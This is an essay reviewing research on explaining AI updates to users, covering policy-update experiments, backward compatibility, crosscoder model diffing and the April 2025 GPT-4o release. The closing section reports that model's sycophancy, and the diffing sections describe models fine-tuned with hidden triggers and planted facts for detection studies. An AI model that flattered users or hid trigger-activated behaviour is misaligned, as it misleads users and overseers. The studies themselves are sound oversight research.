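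After a tutorial, a quiz and three practice games, each participant went through five rounds. In each round, they watched the agent play on a board and corrected any move they disliked by entering the one they preferred. A program then selected the policy in the current policy's neighbourhood that agreed with the most corrections.

This procedure can easily choose a worse policy. Suppose a participant corrects the agent three times, twice to keep it out of lava and once to make it collect a green ball. A candidate that matches all three corrections will win even if it also collects every red ball. The program counts only agreement with corrections, so it doesn't penalize a candidate for changing moves that the participant was happy with. A budget for changed actions, like Yao and colleagues' κ, would at least limit such changes.

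How participants learned about the update depended on their group:

- The notice-only group read that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically.
- The same-board group watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just used for corrections.
- The random-board group watched both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- The salient-contrast group watched both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

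Participants outside the notice-only group then chose whether to keep the old policy or adopt the new one. Before each comparison, the researchers told them that an update could make the agent better or worse. The researchers recruited 308 people through the research platform Prolific and excluded those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. This left 280 participants, in groups of 62 to 76.

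### Which updates people kept

The researchers scored each choice in two ways. A choice was correct *locally* if the chosen policy did better on the board used for corrections, and correct *across boards* if it had the higher average score on the set of 18. In the notice-only group, 74% of updates were improvements locally and 65% across boards, so someone who accepted every update without looking would have been right at those rates.

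The salient-contrast group made the most correct choices across boards, significantly more than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and each of the other two (p < 0.0001). The advantage over the same-board group came mainly from harmful updates:

| Update | Standard | Same board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Across boards | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct |
| Helpful | Across boards | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
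| Harmful | Local | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Helpful | Local | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct |

The test statistic for the top row is consistent with people rejecting 56 of 77 harmful updates in the salient-contrast group and 29 of 69 in the same-board group. The same-board group, who had watched the new policy on the familiar board, thus did worse than a coin toss. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 to 46 percentage points. It should be somewhat wider, because the researchers' tests count repeated choices by one person as choices by different people. Earlier choices also affected which policies a person compared later, so the groups didn't face exactly the same updates.

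The random-board group also saw both policies side by side, yet made significantly fewer correct choices across boards than the salient-contrast group. This helps to settle the question that Amitai and Amir's first study left open, because it shows that the choice of situation matters, not just the display. If two policies differ only near lava, they will look the same on a random board with little lava.

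For helpful updates, people judged the local effect better when they saw the same board, as one would expect. But part of that advantage comes from the scoring. People made one choice per update, and some updates improve play on the correction board but make it worse on average, so no choice is right by both standards. A participant who saw the salient board and sensibly rejected such an update would lose a point on the local measure.

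The same-board group's advantage over the notice-only group on the local measure was not significant (p = 0.088). Even on the board they had watched, people were not clearly better than a rule that accepts every update. That rule does well when three in four updates are improvements, but it never rejects a harmful one.

### Do people assume that feedback helps?

Solomon and colleagues say people were poor at detecting harmful updates because they tend to assume that feedback always improves an agent. Their experiment can't establish this, because the people who saw no demonstration also couldn't reject the update. A group that read the notice and could then reject the update would have shown what people assume by default.

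The same-board group had another reason to accept harmful updates. The program had selected the new policy to match corrections made on that board, so the update often looked good there. The notice-only figures imply that at least a quarter of the updates that failed to help across boards did help on the correction board. Anyone who accepted one of these after watching it may have reasoned correctly from an unrepresentative example. The paper's references to earlier research on trust in automation are worth checking against the originals, since its reference list gives the wrong title and conference for Amitai and Amir's paper.

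Other experiments found the opposite. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people worked with a simulated system that located objects in images. Those who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan extended that experiment to test separately the effects of correcting the system and of believing that corrections change it. People who redrew the system's boxes around objects rated it as less accurate than did people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Believing that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. Everyone thought that it got worse over time, although its accuracy never changed.

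Honeycutt and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a system that sorted texts by topic. Participants adjusted its list of the most relevant words, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. The kind of feedback had no effect on trust, and everyone thought the system had improved, although it again had not changed. One explanation is that drawing a box makes people look closely at a definite mistake, while adjusting a word list feels more like teaching the system their own view.

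As with the images, most corrections in the ball-collecting task concerned definite mistakes, because the task had a points table. On average, participants in every group rated the trained agent as less skilled than themselves. That doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply assume their feedback worked, though they could think the agent had improved and still consider it a poor player. A nurse might see progress that isn't there after adjusting how politely the hospital robot approaches visitors, but overlook a real improvement after spending a week stopping it from hitting door frames.

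### Handing over the controls

After five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent should play one more game. Their bonus depended on the score. The researchers also measured the quality of each person's final agent by its average score over the 18 boards.

The salient-contrast group ended up with the best agents, with a mean score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 for the notice-only group (p < 0.0001). Part of the difference from the notice-only group probably comes from having any choice at all, because that group could not reject harmful updates.

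The salient-contrast group also delegated to the agent most often. Its delegation rate, inferred from the test statistics, was about 16 percentage points higher than the random-board group's (p = 0.02), 13 points higher than the same-board group's (p = 0.068) and 12 points higher than the notice-only group's (p = 0.078). Only the 16-point difference was significant. These p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them.

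It is unclear whether participants benefited from the extra delegation. Solomon and colleagues designed the task so that people could easily spot the agent's mistakes, and many participants may well have been better players than their agents. If so, delegating would have cost them money. Checking this would require comparing each agent's score with the score its owner would have achieved.

The salient-contrast group provides more direct evidence of trust calibration. In that group, people who delegated had better agents than people who kept the controls (p = 0.006), as one would expect if people could tell how good their own agent was. The researchers found no significant difference in the other groups. But the paper doesn't report a test of whether the relationship was stronger in the salient-contrast group than in the others, and a significant result in only one group can arise by chance.

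The salient-contrast group also rated its agents higher, at 3.64 on a seven-point scale where 4 means "as skilled as I am". The ratings were 3.13 in the same-board group (one-sided p = 0.026) and 3.09 in the notice-only group (p = 0.014). The higher ratings may have been accurate, since the salient-contrast group's agents were better than the notice-only group's.

Average satisfaction ratings were 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for salient contrast and 4.61 for a random board, and the differences were not significant. People rated the same board highest for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent, at 5.06 compared with 4.55 for salient contrast (p = 0.042). That rating is reasonable, because the same board does show what became of each correction. But a developer who relied on it would choose the demonstration with which people accepted most of the harmful updates.

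### Choosing a board without knowing the answer

The program found the salient board by comparing the two policies' scores under the true point values. A real system may not have these values, and developers often ask for feedback because they can't write down everything users care about. If they could, the software that picks the board could also calculate which policy is better and discard harmful updates without asking anybody. The 72.7% is therefore best read as evidence of what people can do with a well-chosen demonstration, not of what a working product would achieve.

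Amitai and Amir's ranking avoids this problem because it needs only the agents' own estimates. However, Solomon and colleagues trained their six policies with different weights, and the resulting differences can cancel out in the ranking. If one policy was trained to seek red balls and the other to avoid them, each policy's estimates may favour its own end point, and the disagreement may rank low. Neither set of estimates would reflect a harm that both rewards left out, such as patients being woken by a chime.

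A developer could instead count events without assigning points to them. For each board, a program could record how many balls of each colour each policy collects and how often it enters lava, then show the user the board where these counts differ most. The user would decide whether the difference is good. The developer would still have to choose which events to count and how to compare a ball with a lava tile, but wouldn't need to know the user's preferences in advance. Solomon and colleagues did not test this kind of selection.

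Even with the true point values, the board with the largest difference can mislead viewers. Suppose an update loses 1 point on each of 17 boards and gains 10 on the last. The agent gets about 0.4 points worse on average, but the demonstration shows the board with the gain, so a viewer would accept the update. Some of the harmful updates that the salient-contrast group accepted may have been of this kind. The same method could be useful to a safety inspector when an update helps slightly on almost every board but fails badly on one, because the demonstration would show the failure. Showing a typical board next to the extreme one would help viewers tell these cases apart.

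The judgement was easier in this setting than it would be in a hospital, because participants knew the exact value of everything on the board and a whole run lasted at most 70 steps. A nurse watching two robots cross a ward has to weigh a minute saved against a startled patient, and may not see the event that matters in a single run.

The experiment also did not test whether people could predict the agent's behaviour, since nobody had to name its next move. A participant might see the old policy walk through lava and the new one go round it, and rightly adopt the new one, without knowing whether it would give up a blue ball on the far side of the lava. Participants could learn this from a line of text such as "now avoids lava, even to reach a blue ball", but the researchers did not compare demonstrations with written descriptions of the change.

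## Working with a decision aid after it has been updated

People who compared the ball-collecting policies could refuse an update, but people who work with an AI system often can't. They have to decide case by case whether to follow the new version, using what they learned about the old version's weaknesses. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how a system can change while the user's understanding of it doesn't, so that their reasons for relying on it stop being valid without warning. This problem is called *update opacity*. The experiments on it concern systems that advise on one case at a time, not agents that follow a policy.

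### A better model and a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, and in a shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied people who had learned when to trust an AI and then received a new version. They borrowed a term from software engineering, where an update is *backward compatible* if older programs still work with it. For an AI system, they measure compatibility as a share:

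compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1.

In their example, a doctor uses a system that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Suppose the old version is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, all of them young. The doctor therefore accepts its predictions for elderly patients and judges the rest alone. If the doctor judges those correctly, the team makes no mistakes. The new version is wrong about only 20 patients, but all of them are elderly. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%, yet a doctor who keeps the old habit now accepts 20 wrong predictions.

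The compatibility of this update is 930 ÷ 950, or 0.98. This score doesn't take into account which patients the 20 new errors concern, so it would be the same if they were all young patients, whom the doctor checks anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore define *local* compatibility, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. A developer with thousands of users rarely knows what each of them trusts, so the overall score is a substitute.

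To test the effect on people, the researchers had Mechanical Turk workers label 150 box-like objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The true labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the task alone. For each object, workers could accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on objects that were blue and square.

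After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, the errors still fell on the same kind of object. A second group got a compatible update, which limited the errors to a smaller set, such as small blue squares. A third got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update raised players' earnings. Players with the incompatible update earned less than they would have with the old Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

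The payments explain much of this result. A player who knew the old pattern perfectly earned 3.2 cents per object on average, and one who learned the new pattern perfectly would earn 3.4 cents. But a player who stuck to the old rule would earn only 0.2 cents per object if all the new errors fell on objects the player trusted. With 75 objects left, a player who needed five or more objects to relearn would have been better off without the update, and the first new error wouldn't appear, on average, until about the seventh object.

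Over a longer period, players would do better with the better model. A player who needed 20 objects to relearn would be ahead after about 320 objects. The damage from an incompatible update therefore depends on how soon the next update follows, as well as on how serious a mistake is.

One sentence about where Marvin now fails could have spared players the relearning, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test such a description. They doubt that these descriptions are often practical, because updates may come too frequently for busy experts to study, and a new version can differ from the old one in many places that nobody can summarise readably. They see compatible training as a complement to explanation because it leaves users with less to relearn.

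### Protecting what the old version got right

Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility, meaning that the new model still gets right the cases the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models ranked cases better, but they kept only 40% to 76% of the old models' correct answers. A new model that keeps 40% can match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. If the old model was right more often than that, the update reduced accuracy even though it improved ranking.

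Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports a test on which an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy, from 72.7% to 72.9%, while 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. Developers can't easily warn users about these new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of open language models and found that no single signal, including the old model's uncertainty, reliably identified them.

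Bansal and colleagues' remedy is an extra penalty during retraining. Let L be the usual penalty for a case, which grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The new penalty is

L + λ × D

where D equals L if the old model got the case right, and zero otherwise. With λ = 3, errors on cases that the old model got right count four times as much as other errors. The developer chooses λ, and in the researchers' tests, moderate values bought extra compatibility for little loss of performance. Higher values cost more.

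The drawback arises because giving more weight to the training cases the old model got right, say 95% of them, is much the same as giving less weight to the other 5%, which are the cases an update is supposed to fix.

The researchers also tried penalising the new model for any departure from the old model's probabilities, either on all examples or only on those the old model had got right. Both versions did worse. The first teaches the new model to copy the old model's mistakes, and both teach it to copy the old model's poorly calibrated confidence.

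The penalty on all departures from the old model is closer to the budget κ in Yao and colleagues' method, which counts every changed action whether the old one was good or bad. The penalty on new errors protects only correct old behaviour. This difference matters for explanations because a perfectly compatible update can still take a long description. If a new model fixes 50 unrelated errors and makes no new ones, a full list of changes has 50 entries, even though a user who ignores them all is no worse off than before. An update that changes one rule has a very short description but may be wrong wherever that rule applies.

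Someone who works with a decision aid needs a different list of changes from someone who wants to predict it. The user most urgently needs to know about new errors in cases where they used to trust the aid. Errors that the update fixed are less urgent, because a user who doesn't know about a fix only does some unnecessary checking. A list of changed answers includes both kinds, and nobody can tell them apart unless the developer knows the correct answers.

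MUSCLE's method for language models, a small add-on trained for compatibility, had mixed results. In the Llama update, it reduced the share of newly wrong answers from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. The update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 had already improved accuracy by eight points on another test. With the add-on, the share of newly wrong answers in that update rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%.

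### The same advice for different reasons

An update can also change a system's explanations while its answers stay the same. Wang and Yin (2023) isolated this effect in *Watch Out for Updates*. Participants judged 30 cases with advice from an AI, which highlighted the two features that contributed most to each answer. Halfway through, they read that the model was being updated. All participants then received the same answers, but depending on the participant, the explanations were identical to those the old model would have given, partly different, or almost entirely different.

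In one experiment, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them knew little about. In the other two, they predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. For the loan experiments, an earlier survey had established which features people considered relevant, such as income and credit score, and which they considered irrelevant, such as the applicant's state. In one loan experiment, the changed explanations switched from irrelevant features to relevant ones, and in the other they did the reverse.

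The table compares people whose explanations changed almost entirely with people whose explanations stayed the same. Differences are in standard deviations.

| | Mushrooms | Loans, towards relevant features | Loans, towards irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 361 | 394 | 412 |
| Change in how often they followed the AI | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
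| Change in stated trust | No reliable difference | +0.27 | −0.20 |
| Change in satisfaction | No reliable difference | +0.38 | −0.39 |

The 95% intervals for the two differences in trust just include zero. Among people who had learned the old model's patterns, the differences were about twice as large and clearly nonzero.

These people were a minority. Wang and Yin had chosen the first 15 cases so that participants kept seeing the same three patterns, such as "good credit score and an income of $40,000 to $60,000, so will not default". In a quiz at the halfway point, only 27% to 29% of participants answered all three questions about these patterns correctly. This is a problem for any explanation that ends in "same as before", because it relies on people knowing how the model behaved before. In the maze experiment nearly everybody remembered Alice's rule, but they had practised it until they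 got it right. People who only work alongside a model may not learn even three simple rules.

In all three experiments, the more people thought the explanations had changed, the more they thought accuracy had improved. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements and take a big change as a sign of a big improvement. But participants rated both things at the end by agreeing or disagreeing with positively worded statements, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which alone would produce a correlation. In the third experiment, people who found the new explanations less consistent with what they knew also rated the new model as less accurate, which worked against the effect of perceived change.

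The result for reliance is harder to interpret. Since the model's answers were the same in every group, it was reasonable for participants to follow them equally often. But participants in the third experiment read that the new model judged loans by things like the month someone opened their first credit account, and they liked it less but followed it as often as before. If the explanation was meant to help them verify the update, it raised doubts that didn't change their decisions. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes this kind of calibration failure from cases where people's beliefs change too little or not at all. A better explanation might fix those cases, but people who change their beliefs without changing their reliance may need clearer guidance on how to act on what they believe.

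Wang and Yin recommend emphasising the parts of an explanation that have changed and saying why they changed. They did not test this.

### "The model has been updated"

The shortest explanation of an update is a notice that it happened. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested such a notice on 300 people. Half judged whether an AI had correctly named animals, and half did the same for shapes. Some items were familiar, such as a cat or a circle. Others were obscure animals or invented shapes, so people had to decide whether to trust the AI. The AI correctly named 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

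Before the last ten, one group read a message that the AI's underlying model had been updated, and waited six seconds. Other groups read an apology, a promise to do better or a denial of responsibility, and one group read nothing. Average trust (on a scale from 1 to 7) had fallen during the bad spell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. At the end, people who had read about the update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had read nothing, in both tasks (p = 0.001). People who had read the promise trusted it no more than those who had read nothing, and people who had read the denial trusted it least.

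After the notice, people trusted the AI more than they had at the start, although its accuracy was the same. The paper presents this as a success, but it was one only if people had trusted the AI too little to begin with, which the trust scale can't show. The paper also compares the messages only on these trust ratings, not on how often people accepted the AI's answers.

The notice was true, since accuracy did recover. No group read it before an update that failed to help, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed the failure. I expect many would have been misled for a while, because several participants said they assumed an updated model would be more accurate. Nothing in a notice like this helps a reader tell whether the update fixed the model or introduced a new fault.

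Pareek and colleagues also studied how people judge answers they can't check. In the shape task, the odds that someone accepted the AI's name for an unfamiliar shape were about 1.6 times higher if it had just named a familiar one correctly. This inference is sensible when the AI is about equally good at both. It can fail badly after an update, because a new version may stay accurate on the easy cases that everyone checks but lose accuracy on the hard ones.

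Users could check an update more thoroughly if they still had the old version. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users discuss new chatbot releases, recommends keeping established models available during a transition where possible. Users could then try hard cases on both versions and look more closely where the answers differ.

### Sharing a corridor with the new version

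In all these experiments, the person made the final decision on each case, and that decision didn't affect which case came next. The hospital robot is different because a nurse can't approve its steps one by one, and each step affects the situation it faces next.

Compatibility is also harder to define for a policy, because several actions may be equally good. Suppose an update makes the robot pass people on the left instead of the right. Both actions are correct, so the update introduces no errors and its compatibility is 1. But a nurse who has learned to step aside for the old robot will step into the new one's path. When people move around an agent rather than take advice from it, keeping the old behaviour can matter even if the new behaviour is just as good. A budget on changed actions would count this switch, but a penalty on new errors would not.

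The score also compares the two versions on a fixed set of cases, but an updated robot may reach states that the old one never did. Developers could simulate the old policy in those states, though no nurse would have learned to rely on its answers there.

Relearning would probably take longer too. Marvin's players saw their reward after every object, so they could spot a new error at once. If a parcel arrives four minutes late, the nurse has to work out which of the robot's many steps caused the delay, and whether the robot would have done any better before the update with the same people in its way.

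## Short accounts of what fine-tuning changed in a language model

The hospital robot has 80 states, so someone could check each one and list every changed action. A language model accepts any text, and its "action" is a set of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a general model into a chatbot or corrects its behaviour, shifts those probabilities at least slightly for almost every input. A complete list of changes would never end, so a usable account has to group them. Researchers call this *model diffing*. Some look inside the model for concepts that only one version uses, and others compare the two versions' replies and describe the differences in words.

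### One dictionary for two models

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *crosscoder*, which describes the activations of two models with a single dictionary of *features*. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as a request for harmful instructions, and only a few features are active at a time.

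Let h_base(x) and h_chat(x) be the activations before and after fine-tuning, for a text x. The crosscoder computes how active each feature j is, fⱼ(x), which is zero or more. Each feature also has two directions, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. Leaving out constants, the crosscoder approximates the activations as

ĥ_base(x) = Σ fⱼ(x) bⱼ and ĥ_chat(x) = Σ fⱼ(x) cⱼ

and training minimises

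‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first two terms are the approximation errors for the two models. The third is the sparsity term, which charges for every active feature in proportion to its activity and the lengths of its two directions. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the approximation rougher.

If only the chat model uses a concept, the base model's direction for it is useless, so the penalty shrinks that direction to zero. The features with no base direction should therefore be the concepts that fine-tuning added. Lindsey and colleagues called their results very preliminary and could not interpret many of the features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were hard to interpret because they tended to be active more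 often and to mix several meanings.

### How the penalty invents changes

Some of these features existed before fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the sparsity term can make a concept both models share look like a product of fine-tuning.

In *complete shrinkage*, the base model has the concept only weakly. Suppose λ is 0.6 and a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. Representing it fully in the base model would add 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to the penalty and remove only 0.25² = 0.0625 from the error. Representing it partially would also add more to the penalty than it removed from the error, so training sets the base direction to zero and the concept wrongly looks new.

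In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder describes the same concept with different features in the two models. The penalty is f(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) for one shared feature and f‖b‖ + f‖c‖ for two separate features, one for each model. These are equal, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. A reader of the resulting list would conclude that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another, when nothing had changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of features pointing in exactly the same direction.

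To detect both problems, they take the chat direction of a supposedly new feature and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) cⱼ − h_base(x)‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way and divide the base model's value by it. A ratio near 0 means that only the chat model has the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's approximation and on its error distinguishes the two problems, because a shrunken concept appears in the error and a decoupled one appears in the approximation.

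Their correction, a *BatchTopK* crosscoder, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the most active features across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so a weak base direction can remain. Because of the limit, a duplicated concept uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with about 100 features active at a time. The original kind produced 3,176 apparently new features, most of which failed the check. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer, and most of them passed. The original crosscoder's sparsity penalty had made the list of changes longer, because it applies to the features active on each text rather than to the number of differences between the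 models. Yao and colleagues' budget similarly limits changed actions rather than how much a reader has to learn.

### What the new features explain

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added some of them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% near the start of a reply, where the gap was largest.

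Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features that looked newest, the newer-looking half closed 50% of the early gap and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the newer-looking half did no better than the other. So the BatchTopK list contains changes that matter, but closing half the early gap took 1,588 features, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The crosscoder's approximation error also contained at least as much information about whole replies as its features did.

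There may be a shorter description of what fine-tuning changed. About 40% of the new features were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone worked at least as well as adding the better half of the features.

Some individual features are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, and was more than three times as active for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?" Another responds when the user states something false. These features show what the chat model detects, but not whether it then corrects the user or plays along. The researchers used automated scores to compare how interpretable the features were, and did not have people use the list to predict a reply. They note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is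 now active in different situations.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that earlier crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour. Their version prioritises directions that differ between the original and fine-tuned models. In tests on ten models with known changes, such as planted false facts, it found features that caused the new behaviour, and causal interventions confirmed this. Its performance matched that of simpler methods that don't use a dictionary of features.

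### Differences in plain sentences

Most users would find a sentence about what fine-tuning changed more helpful than a direction in a layer. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of producing such sentences from replies alone. Both start with two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model notes the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar notes, and the language model summarises each group. The other method uses a dictionary of features from a separate model and describes the features that are active more often in one model's replies than in the other's.

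A language model then tested each sentence on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, it compared the two models' unlabelled replies and picked the one that showed the described behaviour more strongly, or neither. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which it picked a reply. *Accuracy* is the share of those picks that went to the model named in the sentence, so guessing would score 50%. The last column below is the product of the two, which is the share of all prompts on which it picked the named model's reply.

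| Described behaviour | Frequency | Accuracy | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen states false or unsupported things | 39.1% | 71.3% | 27.9% |
| Gemini preview uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini preview uses clear headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 61.2% |

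The researchers fine-tuned Qwen, a Chinese model, on risky financial advice. The perfect score for the first sentence is based on 17 prompts, so the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. Average accuracy across all the sentences was above 87% for the fine-tuned models. It was only 63.4% with the first method and 72.3% with the second for two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a real product update.

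These figures come from a judge that matched a sentence to replies it could already read, so they don't show how well a user could predict a reply from the sentence. The new Gemini version used tables in 13.9% of replies, up from 0.7%. A user who knew this and expected a table every time would be wrong 86% of the time, because the sentence doesn't specify which prompts lead to tables. The same model wrote the sentences and acted as the judge, although the researchers confirmed the increase in tables by counting them.

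Both methods missed one planted change, which made Gemma assume its user was female, for example when asked what to wear to a wedding. Their sentences described shorter and more repetitive replies, which were real side effects, but not the assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those, fewer than 7% of replies showed it, with no significant difference between the two models.

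Methods that use more than the text of the replies might do better with such changes. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for shifts in token probabilities, which can show traces of fine-tuning even on unrelated text. But Kempf and colleagues found mainly formatting differences at the points where the two Gemini versions' probabilities diverged most. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a tool that translates activations into words can also translate the difference between two models' activations.

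### Accurate sentences that grow long

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. Their judge, also a language model, read one sentence about the difference between the models and a single reply, then scored how well the reply fitted each model. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random reply from the new model gets a higher score than a random reply from the old one, so guessing would give 0.5.

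The average AUC was 0.94 when the researchers had planted a personality through instructions, but it ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 for real changes to a model. The highest values came from training a model on another model's reasoning, and the lowest from making a model forget Harry Potter. The sentences could still reveal unexpected changes. After the researchers edited ten facts in a model, some of them about places such as Tirana, it began to describe entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The model's results on a standard yes-or-no test of its attitudes had barely changed.

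Rewarding accuracy tended to make the sentences long, because a judge can identify a model more reliably from several clues than from one. One sentence about the reasoning-trained model combined six differences, including fewer narrative asides and more step-by-step analysis. Pope and colleagues warn that a sentence can pass the test even if some of its clauses are inaccurate. They also produced shorter, more readable summaries by theme, but didn't test whether those could identify a model.

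A model can also describe its own update. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model to bring up a secret topic, such as basketball, only after a certain code. They then trained an *adapter*, a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned copy name its topic. They tested it on 100 new copies and had a language model rate how similar the stated topic was to the true one. The average rating was 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked a copy without the adapter.

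This could be valuable for verification, since an inspector would learn that somebody had trained the model on basketball. But the answer doesn't include the code, so a reader would expect the model to mention basketball in ordinary conversations, which it never does. The add-on also has to be trained for the kind of change it will describe. One trained to name secret topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

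### Predicting the second model from the first

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) has the design closest to using a list of changes. A language model received some cases, one model's answers to them and a description of how a second model differed, and then had to predict the second model's answers. The two models being compared were small classifiers for tabular data, such as decision trees, rather than language models.

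Predictions were up to 80% correct for decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, but a reader who ignored the description and copied the first model's answers would be right 75% to 80% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90%, a clear improvement over copying, when the description drew on the trees' structure as well as their answers.

For logistic regression, another type of classifier, the best descriptions on one data set led to 64% correct predictions where the two models disagreed and 83% where they agreed. Copying the other model's prediction would have scored 0% and 100%. If the models disagreed on 22% of cases, the description would raise overall accuracy only from 78% to about 79%, because new errors on unchanged cases would offset most of the gains on changed ones. An experiment on an update should therefore report the two kinds of case separately, as Doda and colleagues do.

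None of these studies had people predict an updated language model's behaviour from a list of changes, and no such experiment appears to exist. The studies used language models to judge the sentences and causal tests to evaluate the features. Pope and colleagues used people only to check whether the automated judge could tell that a sentence matched a planted personality. The closest human evidence is from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which tested counterfactual simulatability for a single model. Explanations raised 28 people's accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

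### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users usually learn about an update from a release note. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. In a three-sentence entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality but admitted that it still flattered too much.

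The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of honesty. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Even a complete list of the changes, each with its own good test result, would not have revealed their combined effect.

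Before release, automated evaluations gave positive results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

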